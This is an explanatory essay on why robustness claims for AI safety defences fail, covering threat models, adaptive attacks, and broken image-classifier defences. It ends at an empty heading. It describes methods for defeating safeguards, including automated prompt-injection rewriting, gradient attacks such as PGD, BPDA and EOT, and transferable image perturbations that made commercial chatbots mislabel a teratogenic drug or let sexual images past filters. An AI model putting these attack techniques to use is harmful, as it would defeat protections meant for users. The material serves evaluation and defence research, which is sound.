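# Why strong robustness claims for AI safety methods keep failing, and how to state them

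## What a robustness claim asserts

A robustness claim is a statement that a safety method keeps working when someone deliberately tries to defeat it. Such methods include training chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, placing filters around them, putting invisible watermarks in machine-made images, and trying to remove hazardous knowledge from models that have already been trained. Some people want to defeat these methods, for example to get a refused answer or remove a watermark. Robustness claims have a poor record. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that most papers proposing a defence against manipulated inputs soon turn out to be wrong.

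*Meta-SecAlign* (July 2025) reported a language model that followed prompt injections (instructions hidden in material a model reads, meant to turn it against its user's intent) in 1.9% of cases on the AgentDojo benchmark. Three months later, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) raised that rate to 96%, in a study that got past twelve language-model defences.

Both figures are attack success rates on the same benchmark, but they measure different attacks, so they don't contradict each other. The 1.9% came from a fixed set of injections that predated the defence, while the 96% came from a program that kept rewriting its injections until they worked. The fixed set was also weak, succeeding in only 14.7% of cases against the undefended model.

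### Average case and worst case

Most evaluations in machine learning measure average-case performance. A tester runs the system on a few hundred or a few thousand randomly drawn examples and calculates the error rate. Nobody has picked the examples to make the system fail, so they resemble the inputs the system will get in ordinary use, and a larger sample gives a better estimate.

Robustness is a worst-case property. It depends on the input an attacker would choose, and random sampling is a bad way to find that input. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, and so can hardly tell the system from one that never fails. An attacker can search for the failing input instead of sampling at random, and if the search can reach that input, the attacker has to find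 it only once.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put the difference into symbols. Let $m_\theta$ be a classifier, $x$ an input with correct label $y$, and $\ell$ a penalty for wrong answers. The ordinary expected risk is the average penalty over the data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(m_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

The adversarial risk lets an attacker replace each $x$ with the most damaging $x'$ in a permitted neighbourhood $N_\epsilon(x)$, for instance all images that differ from the original by at most $\epsilon$ in any pixel:

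$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{x'\in N_\epsilon(x)}\ell(m_\theta(x'),y)\Big]$$

Sampling estimates the outer average well. The inner term, the supremum, is harder to estimate because it depends on the worst point in a space far too large to search completely. In practice, testers substitute whatever point a particular attack finds. The quality of the estimate then depends on the quality of the attack, and a larger sample of images doesn't compensate for a weak attack.

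### The parts of a threat model

"This system resists attack" is neither true nor false until someone says which attacks. A threat model is the set of stated assumptions about the attacker. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defence, because a proposal without one is often either unfalsifiable, in Karl Popper's sense, or trivially easy to refute. Researchers have not fully adopted this advice. Two surveys from October 2026, *Towards Safe World Models* and *Physical AI*, still point out that figures for attacks mean nothing without a threat model.

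Authors group the assumptions differently, but a usable claim has to specify six things. A house with a locked door illustrates each one.

- The goal is what the attacker wants: a burglar is after the jewellery, while a vandal is content with a broken window.
- Knowledge is what the attacker has learned about the defence: a burglar may or may not know the make of the lock.
- Access is what the attacker can touch: one burglar can reach only the front door, another has a ladder.
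- The budget is what the attacker can spend: two minutes and a screwdriver, or a long weekend and a drill.
- Timing is when the attacker acts: a dishonest locksmith copies the key before the family moves in, a pickpocket steals it afterwards.
- The measure of success is what counts as a successful attack: the door coming open, or something going missing.

Each of these, including the attacker's goal, can change whether an AI system's defence counts as broken. The makers of a malware detector, for example, may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. An attack that only makes harmless programs look like malware would then not disprove their robustness claim.

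*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) is specific about the attacker's access. The attacker can write anything into the outside material that an AI agent reads, but cannot alter the user's task, the agent's own actions, the model's parameters or the software that runs it. A reader can check whether that description fits a real product.

A robustness claim can limit the attacker in several ways. For image classifiers, the usual limit is on the size of the change to an input, and the usual score is robust accuracy, the share of inputs a classifier still gets right under the worst permitted change. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues that a single score hides too much, because robust accuracy falls as the permitted change grows, and that testers should report the whole curve. A claim can also limit the attacker's computation, and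 authors tend to set this limit conveniently low. Carlini and colleagues remark that few reasonable threat models allow an attacker 100 steps of an optimisation procedure but forbid 1,000. Nasr and colleagues give the attacker a great deal of computing power. They argue that if a cluster of graphics processors can break a defence in a day, the defence lacks the kind of computational security that cryptography offers.

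Attackers can target a model during training or after it is finished, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, makes this one of the main divisions in its taxonomy of attacks. Someone who can slip examples into the training data may plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour when it appears months later. A test that sends hostile inputs to the finished model is unlikely to include the trigger, so a good result doesn't support any claim about attacks made during training.

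The measure of success can matter more than any other part of a robustness claim. An attack success rate may be a share of attempts or a share of targets. If an injection works on 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who can try a hundred times against each target will get through to about 63% of the targets. The measure also depends on how far an attack must go to count as a success. *Towards Safe World Models* asks authors to say whether their attack changed something inside the model, changed its plan or action, or caused actual harm. An attack can succeed by the first standard without causing any harm.

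### What the attacker may know

A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model and its parameters, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Some black-box attackers see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and others see only the finished text. Extra knowledge never makes an attacker weaker, so a defence that holds against a white-box attacker also holds against a black-box attacker with the same goal and budget, but black-box robustness does not guarantee white-box robustness.

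Under Kerckhoffs' principle, a long-standing rule in computer security, a robustness claim should assume that the attacker knows the design, though a replaceable key may stay secret. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, wrote in 1883 that a military cipher must remain safe even if the enemy captures everything except the key. Hiding a design may slow a real attacker down, but designs leak through publications, former employees and the product itself, and a developer cannot quickly replace one that has leaked.

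Carlini and colleagues apply this to machine learning by requiring that the defender can easily replace any secret and that an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers drawn for every input can qualify, as long as the attacker knows how the system draws them. A single random vector added to every output fails the second requirement, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the output the model should have produced from the one it returned.

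Kerckhoffs' principle also implies that tests using adaptive attacks are better evidence of robustness than static evaluations. A static evaluation runs a fixed list of attacks collected before the defence existed. An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is fixed, by someone who knows how it works. Someone who has read a description of a filter can mount an adaptive attack even if they can only send messages to the product behind it, so an adaptive attack need not be white-box. Most of the attackers who threaten a public AI service are probably in this position.

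Static evaluations remain common because they take few resources and are easy to repeat, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that most tests of AI agents still use a fixed attack strategy. These evaluations can identify defences that don't work, but a pass is very weak evidence that a defence is robust. *Towards Safe World Models* does not count a fixed attack on a fixed defence as support for any claim about an attacker who knows the defence or can try repeatedly.

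### Why a test gives only an upper bound

Suppose a tester runs five attacks on an image classifier, counts an image as safe only if all five fail on it, and measures a robust accuracy of 60%. The true robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier gets right under every attack the threat model allows, including attacks nobody has thought of. It is 60% if the five attacks together broke every image that an allowed attack can break, and lower otherwise. Adding a sixth attack can only lower the measured figure or leave it unchanged.

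So the measured figure is an upper bound on robustness. Uesato and colleagues make the same point in terms of risk. Ordinary test error is an unbiased estimate, so its errors in either direction average out over many samples. Measured adversarial risk can be too low but not too high, so it can only make the system look safer than it is. They call the gap between true and measured risk the model's "obscurity" to the attack. A model with high obscurity has many inputs that fool it but that the attack fails to find.

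Their experiments show how misleading the gap can be. They compared two defenses on a standard set of small images, with each pixel allowed to shift by up to 8 steps out of 255. PixelDefend cleans up images before classifying them, while adversarial training trains the classifier on manipulated images. When they re-ran the original tests, robust accuracy was 75% for PixelDefend and 47% for adversarial training. A stronger attack brought PixelDefend below 10% and left adversarial training just under 47%, so anyone relying on the earlier figures would have chosen the less robust defense.

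A published robustness figure can go up only if an error is corrected. For example, an attack may have exceeded the permitted change, or the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded, may have counted failures as successes. Testing cannot establish a lower bound on robustness, which requires a mathematical proof that no permitted change alters the output. At most, an evaluation can, in the words of Nasr and colleagues, "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

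Failed attempts to break a method are evidence of its robustness when the people who made them were skilled, had ample resources and wanted to succeed. This is roughly why cryptographers trust the ciphers they do. The strength of the evidence depends on the quality of the attempts, and it can become outdated. NIST notes that an evaluation measures vulnerability at one moment and may miss what an attacker with more time, resources or luck would find.

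### What counts as a break

A break shows that a claim is false within its stated threat model. Carlini and colleagues use the example of a defence that is claimed to withstand changes to an image up to a certain total size, summed over all the pixels. Defeating it with a change that exceeds this total but keeps every pixel close to its original value shows that the defence may be of limited use. It does not refute the claim, because the claim never covered such changes.

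A case from 2026 includes attacks on both sides of that line. Distillation means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", and companies that sell access to a model want to stop rivals from copying it this way. Antidistillation sampling alters the teacher's choice of words so that its answers stay useful to customers but make poor training material. In its inventors' tests, the student's accuracy fell by about 40% for a 20% fall in the teacher's. The inventors assumed an attacker who sends each of 5,231 school mathematics questions once, sees only the text of the answer, and trains on that text unchanged.

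Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, first deleted the repetitive passages that the defence tends to leave in the teacher's answers. This needs no extra queries or access, and no knowledge of the defence. It recovered much of the student's lost accuracy and so broke the reported figure, which overstated the protection even on the inventors' own assumptions.

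When the researchers next gave the attacker at least twice as many queries as questions, the student recovered almost completely at the defence's three mildest settings. They then let the attacker choose the first word of each answer, using a feature known as prefill. Making every answer begin with "First" added about five percentage points to the student's accuracy. Combined with the extra queries, it almost eliminated the defence's effect at every setting that kept the teacher reasonably accurate. The defence's inventors had not tested an attacker with prefill, so this result does not refute their claim. But it matters a great deal to a company whose interface offers prefill, as DeepSeek's does and as Anthropic's did for earlier Claude models.

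The extra queries are harder to classify. Libon and colleagues point out that earlier tests allowed one query per question, but nobody had argued for that limit. The attack counts as a break if the limit was only a benchmark convention, but it falls outside the threat model if the limit was part of that model. Without a stated query budget, nobody can tell which it was, so the inventors and their critics can both keep believing they are right.

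Authors could exploit the definition by assuming an attacker too weak to ever break the claim. Kerckhoffs' principle rules out the most common such assumption, that the attacker does not know the defence exists, and Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying that attacker. They are more tolerant of other artificial limits, such as requiring every pixel to stay within a fixed distance of its original value. A defence that survives attacks within this limit may still fail in real use, because real attackers have no reason to observe it. But a defence that fails even against these restricted attacks will almost certainly fail against unrestricted ones.

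## Image-classifier defences and attackers who know the defence

Fixed limits on how far each pixel may change come from research on image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "cat" or "truck" to a picture. Defenders in this field often state their whole threat model in one line, saying that the attacker knows everything about the model and may change each pixel by at most a given amount. This makes it fairly easy to tell whether a successful attack disproves the defender's claim or falls outside it.

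An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Let $c(x)$ be the label a classifier gives to image $x$, $c^*(x)$ the correct label, and $D$ a measure of distance between images. For a small limit $\epsilon$, the altered image $x'$ is an adversarial example if

$$D(x,x')\le\epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad c(x')\neq c^*(x).$$

This condition describes an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, which is harder.

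Researchers mostly use three distances to measure how much an image has been changed. $L_0$ counts the pixels that differ, $L_2$ is Euclidean distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a common limit is an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.031, or 8 steps out of 256, which a person will hardly notice. The usual test datasets are MNIST (small grey handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures of ten kinds of object) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 categories).

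### How an attacker finds an adversarial example

A white-box attacker can calculate which changes will do the most damage. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the main benchmark attack. It works as follows:

1. Start from the original image plus a random change within the permitted limit.
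2. Calculate the gradient of the classifier's loss (its penalty for a wrong answer) with respect to the pixels. For each pixel, the gradient shows whether a brighter or a darker value would increase the loss.
3. Move every pixel a small distance $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss.
4. If a pixel is now further than $\epsilon$ from its original value, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
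5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, anywhere from a few dozen to several thousand times.

In symbols, with $L$ for the loss, $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $\Pi$ for the projection, each round computes

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method is an older, quicker and much weaker attack that takes one step of full size $\epsilon$ from the original image.

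PGD fails when the gradient is zero, random or wrong. A defence can therefore stop PGD without removing any adversarial examples, which researchers call gradient masking. An attacker who works out what the defence did to the gradient can usually still find them by another method.

### Defensive distillation

One of the first defences to report very large gains was defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. Unlike in ordinary distillation, the student network is as large as its teacher. The defence depends on the last layer of the classifier, which turns raw scores $z_i$, called logits, into probabilities:

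$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A higher "temperature" $T$ makes a network's output probabilities more even. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and uses its probabilities ("80% a seven, 20% a one") as labels to train a second network. The second network trains at the same temperature but runs at temperature 1 after deployment.

Papernot and colleagues expected this to make the network less sensitive to small changes. In their tests, the success rate of an attack that alters a limited number of pixels fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. They explained the drop by noting that distillation had shrunk the gradients by a factor of up to $10^{30}$.

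The defence's apparent robustness turned out to come entirely from the shrunken gradients. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, noticed that a network trained at temperature 100 learns to make its logits about 100 times larger, to compensate for the division by $T$. At temperature 1 the logits are no longer scaled down, so the most likely label gets a probability so close to 1 that the gradient of the output almost vanishes. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by $T$ again before calculating the gradient, and made two other small changes to the attack that Papernot and colleagues had used. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of the digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded on 86% of digits against an ordinary network, although that comparison is slightly unfair because they had tuned the attack for the distilled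 one.

In the same month, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also withstood the fast gradient sign method. That result held up even when the logits were divided by $T$, and Carlini and Wagner said they could not explain why. But the fast gradient sign method is another weak attack, so withstanding it was little further evidence of robustness. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) used stronger attacks for each of the three distances and found an adversarial example for every image tried on distilled networks. On MNIST, distillation raised the average $L_2$ change needed only from 1.76 to 2.2. Papernot and colleagues had assumed an attacker with access to the trained network, so these attacks broke the defence within its own threat model.

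### Detectors, alone and combined

Since nobody could get classifiers to label adversarial examples correctly, several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such detectors from seven papers against three attackers: one who did not know a detector existed, one who knew the detector completely, and one who knew its type and training method but not its parameters. Even against the first attacker, six of the ten detectors did much worse than originally reported, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. The attacker with complete knowledge evaded all ten.

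One of the detectors depended on the black border around MNIST digits. It looked for unusual activity in the image components that hardly vary among natural images. Adversarial digits showed such activity because the standard attacks changed border pixels, which are nearly always exactly zero in natural MNIST images. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, the difference between natural and adversarial images disappeared. Even on MNIST, an attacker could avoid detection by leaving those components unchanged.

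The detector that did best ran the network 30 times with randomly chosen neurons switched off, and flagged any image on which the answers varied too much. It caught 95% of the CIFAR-10 examples from the attacker who did not know about it. Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack also failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the examples. If they had stopped there, they could have reported a defence that survives an adaptive attack. Instead they found that their optimisation had stalled because it combined two goals, fooling the classifier and making it look certain, whose values were on very different scales. They replaced this with the simpler goal of fooling many copies of the network at once, each with different neurons switched off, and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the changes to the images remained invisible, but they took about five times as much distortion as an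 attack on the undefended network, so Carlini and Wagner called this the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken.

An attacker who faces several detectors has to fool all of them with the same image, so a combination of weak defences might be strong. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested this idea. One of the defences it examined, feature squeezing, compares the classifier's answers on the original image, on a copy with fewer colours and on a smoothed copy, and rejects the image if the answers differ too much. Its inventors had measured 99.74% detection accuracy against attackers who were unaware of it. He, Wei and colleagues evaded it on every image. On MNIST, this took 23% more distortion than defeating the colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10 it took less, which suggests that their attack on colour reduction alone had not found the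 smallest change that would work.

He and colleagues also combined three unrelated detectors, rejecting an image if any of them flagged it. The average distortion an attacker needed rose by 60%, from 0.11 to 0.18, but was still too small to see, partly because the detectors' weaknesses overlapped. Examples built to fool one detector also fooled another between 18% and 96% of the time, depending on the pair.

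### Obfuscated gradients

By 2018 many defenders were testing against white-box iterative attacks such as PGD, and some reported that their defences held. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined every paper accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. This excluded two papers with certificates and one that claimed only black-box robustness, leaving nine. One of the nine presented its method as a way to recognise adversarial examples rather than as a standalone defence.

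Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, which is Athalye and colleagues' term for gradient masking caused by a defence's design. They broke six of these defences completely and one partially, each within the threat model stated in the defence's original paper. The table gives the accuracy that remained under their attacks.

| Defence | Images | Largest permitted change | Kind of obfuscated gradient | Accuracy under attack |
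|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($L_\infty$) | Shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($L_\infty$) | Shattered | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 ($L_2$, normalised) | Shattered | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($L_\infty$) | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 ($L_\infty$) | Stochastic | 0% |
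| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($L_\infty$) | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 ($L_2$, normalised) | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($L_\infty$) | None | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 ($L_\infty$) | None | 15% |

The rows should not be read as a ranking, because the datasets differ in difficulty and the last row allows only half the usual change. Thermometer encoding, input transformations and PixelDefend were also proposed in combination with adversarial training, but the table shows each defence without it.

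Shattered gradients arise when a defence contains a step with no usable derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces the brightness of each pixel with a string of ones and zeros, so that on a ten-level scale 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the string as it was, and the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues' answer was to run the real defence forwards but to substitute a smooth approximation for the awkward step when calculating the gradient. They named this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. If the defence is a clean-up step $g$ whose output looks much like its input, the attacker can simply pretend that $g$ does nothing:

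$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}}\approx\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

Each BPDA step is slightly wrong, but the errors largely cancel over many steps. The attack introduced with thermometer encoding left the defence with 50% accuracy at the 0.031 limit, while BPDA reduced it to 0%.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that act at random. One of the nine resized each image by a random amount and padded it with blank pixels in a random position. A gradient calculated for one random draw is a poor guide to the next. The attacker can instead average over many draws, a technique called Expectation over Transformation:

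$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\,[f(t(x))]=\mathbb{E}_{t}\,[\nabla_x f(t(x))]$$

Here $t$ is the random transformation. The resizing defence had kept 32.8% accuracy against an attack on a small fixed set of transformations, and its inventors had dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues sampled the transformations instead of trying them all. Accuracy fell to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

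Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defence runs a network repeatedly, feeding each output back in as the next input. The gradient through such a loop is a product of many factors, so it tends to become extremely small or extremely large. An attacker can avoid the loop by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged. Defense-GAN replaces each image with the closest one that an image generator can produce, and Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs. In principle these examples defeat the defence entirely, but Defense-GAN's search for the closest image is imperfect and disturbed them. The defence was therefore protected by a flaw in its implementation, which is a poor reason to trust it. Athalye and colleagues fell back on BPDA, which worked on 45% of images, making this the partial break among the seven.

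Athalye and colleagues also listed five results that should make a tester suspect the attack before crediting the defence:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one. The iterative attack is probably stuck.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one, although the white-box attacker has strictly more information.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images. An attacker who may replace the whole picture should always succeed.
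- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient-based search finds none.
- Raising the permitted change does not raise the attack success rate.

The paper that introduced thermometer encoding had reported one of these signs. The version combined with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy under the paper's white-box attack, but only 67% on adversarial examples made using a different model, without access to the defended one. Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 30%. The signs show only that an attack is malfunctioning, so a defence that shows none of them may still be weak, and the list may not cover every case of masking.

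### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

Defenders responded to these breaks by trying adaptive attacks on their own defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then examined thirteen defences from the leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition, and nearly all had come with an adaptive test. All thirteen proved less robust than first reported, and the attacks used only well-known tools. The teams behind twelve of the defences replied and confirmed the results. Tramèr and colleagues had picked the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for all published defences, but they reported every defence they had picked.

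A detector called The Odds are Odd shows how a sensible adaptive attack can miss. It adds random noise $\delta$ to an image and watches what happens to the logits. For the predicted label $y$ and any other label $i$, it calculates

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[z(x+\delta)_i-z(x+\delta)_y\big]}_{s_1}+\underbrace{z(x)_y-z(x)_i}_{s_2}$$

and rejects the image if the sum is too large. The first term, $s_1$, is large when noise easily pushes the model towards another label. The second, $s_2$, is large when the model is unusually confident. An attack that makes the smallest possible change keeps $s_2$ low, but it leaves the image so close to the boundary between two labels that noise tips it over, and $s_1$ gives it away. PGD has the opposite problem, since it keeps pushing until the model is far more confident than it would be on a natural image.

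The detector's inventors had built an adaptive attack by combining PGD with Expectation over Transformation. This made the examples resistant to noise, which lowered $s_1$, but it didn't address the excessive confidence reflected in $s_2$. Tramèr and colleagues changed the goal of the attack. They picked an ordinary image of another class and altered the attacked image until its logits matched that image's, which gave it a normal level of confidence. The detector caught 17% of these examples, compared with the 71.4% its inventors had reported. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the new goal over the noise, the detector caught none, although it still rejects some natural images by mistake.

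In another case, the inventors chose a reasonable attack but stopped it too early, and breaking the defence took no insight into how it worked. Ensemble Diversity trains several networks to give different predictions for the unlikely labels, in the hope that no small change will fool them all. Its inventors reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for pixel changes of up to 0.01, after running PGD for only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues made the steps three times larger, and accuracy fell to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 50 lowered it to 20%, and 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Repeating the attack from several random starting points lowered it to 7%. They then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted image and moves back towards the original, and a few repetitions reduced accuracy to zero.

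Attacks on some other defences had smaller effects. Tramèr and colleagues had expected Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, a set of detectors, to withstand attack. The robust accuracy of one version fell from 30% to 11% and that of the other from 55% to 37%, because the inventors' attack was designed to fool every detector, when fooling one was enough. The lower figures are still upper bounds, though Tramèr and colleagues gave reasons to think they are close to the true values. The defence is simple, and doubling the number of attack steps and adding restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point.

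These cases had little in common except that the inventor's attack did not fit the defence. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that a tester has to design an attack by hand for each defence, and they thought nobody could automate this. Nasr and colleagues have since automated part of the work for language models, with a program that rewrites prompt injections.

### Why adversarial training held, and what it costs

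Adversarial training kept nearly all of its reported robustness through these years. Mądry and colleagues measured 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2017, while Athalye and colleagues obtained 47% and Uesato and colleagues just under 47%. The method uses PGD to alter each batch of training images, then trains the network on the altered images with their correct labels. The aim is therefore to minimise adversarial risk directly, with PGD approximating the worst-case attacker.

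The resulting robustness extends to other attacks only if PGD comes close to finding the worst permitted change. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but the final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD, though a much worse image could still exist somewhere that gradients don't lead to.

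PGD also works properly on an adversarially trained network, though it succeeds less often. Athalye and colleagues noted that Mądry and colleagues had checked for all five warning signs. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' white-box attacks left 46% accuracy and their black-box attacks left 64%, so the white-box attacks were stronger, as expected. Mądry and colleagues also published the models and invited others to attack them. Their claim survived partly because it was modest, since a classifier with 46% robust accuracy gets more than half of all images wrong under attack.

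Adversarial training needs a strong attack. When designers combined it with a defence that masks gradients, the network trained against a weakened attack and often ended up less robust than with adversarial training alone. This happened with thermometer encoding and again with k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the largest signals in each layer and so makes the network's output jump erratically. The k-Winners-Take-All paper reported 50% accuracy under attack for the combined defence. Tramèr and colleagues reduced that accuracy to 0.16% by averaging gradients over 20,000 random points around each image, which smoothed out the jumps.

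Adversarial training makes a classifier partly robust to the kind of change seen in training, but it takes a lot of computation and tends to cause more mistakes on ordinary images. Ten steps of PGD mean ten extra gradient calculations for every image on every pass through the training data. Mądry and colleagues found that the method also needs much larger networks than ordinary classification does, because the boundary between labels has to be more complicated. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues noted that other researchers had found it hard to scale up to ImageNet, and that training only on $L_\infty$ changes gives limited protection against changes measured in other ways.

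### Image attacks on commercial models in 2026

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) argues that invisible changes to images began to matter when people started asking chatbots about pictures. Before then, critics could reasonably doubt their importance, because someone who wants to fool a camera can use a sticker. But if a chatbot misidentifies a picture that looks normal to the user, the user has no way of knowing that its confident answer is about something else. In one of the paper's examples, a model is given an altered picture of a drug that causes birth defects and tells the user that it is generally safe to take during pregnancy.

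The attackers in this study knew far less than those in the earlier ones, because they had no access to the commercial models' parameters or design. They ran plain PGD on several publicly available CLIP models, which match pictures with text, and altered each image until those models processed it like a different picture of the attacker's choosing. The altered images also fooled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. In hundreds of attempts to make models misidentify a person or let sexual images past a filter, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models. These rates probably understate the danger, since a real attacker could test many altered images in private and publish only the ones that work.

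Refusal training doesn't help here, because the model is answering honestly about what it perceives. That honesty also limits the attack, since a model with access to the news will not report a celebrity's death just because someone has altered a photograph. But an attacker who also writes the question can get around this limit. Zhang and colleagues took a picture of a headline about the death of an unnamed billionaire, altered it so that Grok perceived a portrait of Elon Musk, and asked who it was. Grok named Musk, which was correct for the portrait it perceived, but anyone reading the exchange would have taken the answer as confirmation that he was dead.

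The study shows that an attacker needed little in 2026. The basic techniques were about a decade old, and Zhang and colleagues describe the robustness of image models as a "still largely unsolved" problem. The results do not refute a published robustness claim, because the study did not test a defence that promised to stop such images.

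## Proofs of robustness and inputs outside the proof

When Athalye and colleagues reviewed the defences of 2018, they left out two papers that came with certificates. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated set alters the model's output, so no new attack within that set can refute it. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certificate for changes up to a given size. Unlike a test result, it is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

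Such guarantees are hard to get for a neural network. A complete verifier takes a network, an image and a set of permitted changes to the image, and either proves that none of them changes the network's label or produces one that does. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that this problem is NP-complete for common networks, so in the worst case the computing time becomes impractical as networks grow. Randomized smoothing avoids this difficulty by having the network classify many noisy copies of the image and proving a guarantee about the majority label. This proof works for any network.

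### Randomized smoothing

Others had already proposed the method when Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the largest radius it can guarantee. It turns any classifier into a "smoothed" one:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Run the original classifier on every copy.
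3. Return the label with the most votes.

Suppose a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies would get the winning label, with $p$ above one half. In the two-class case, the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change as long as the $L_2$ size of the attacker's change stays below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)=0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)\approx 2.33$. With more than two classes, the formula still holds if all the other labels count as a single class.

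The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and an attacker who moves the image by $\delta$ moves the cloud by the same amount. If $\delta$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, and most of the votes can't change. Cohen and colleagues then looked for the classifier that would lose the most votes, given only that it started with a share $p$. Its boundary is a flat plane at right angles to the attacker's change, and its share falls to

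$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which is above one half exactly when $\lVert\delta\rVert_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Because such a classifier could exist, nobody can prove a larger radius from $p$ alone.

For example, $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$ give a radius of about 1.16. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. Spread evenly, a change of size 1.16 comes to $1.16/\sqrt{3072}\approx 0.021$ per value, a little over 5 steps out of 255. The radius also covers changing a single value from 0 to 1. But the certificate doesn't cover every change allowed to the usual $L_\infty$ attacker, who may shift each value by up to 0.031, because shifting all 3,072 values by that much is a change of $L_2$ size 1.7.

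Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies and used a cautious lower bound, which left at most a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the radius can't exceed about $3.8\sigma$. More noise allows larger radii but also obscures the image. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy was 67% at $\sigma=0.25$ and 44% at $\sigma=1$. The voting is also slow. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify 50,000 ImageNet images this way at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor.

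### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

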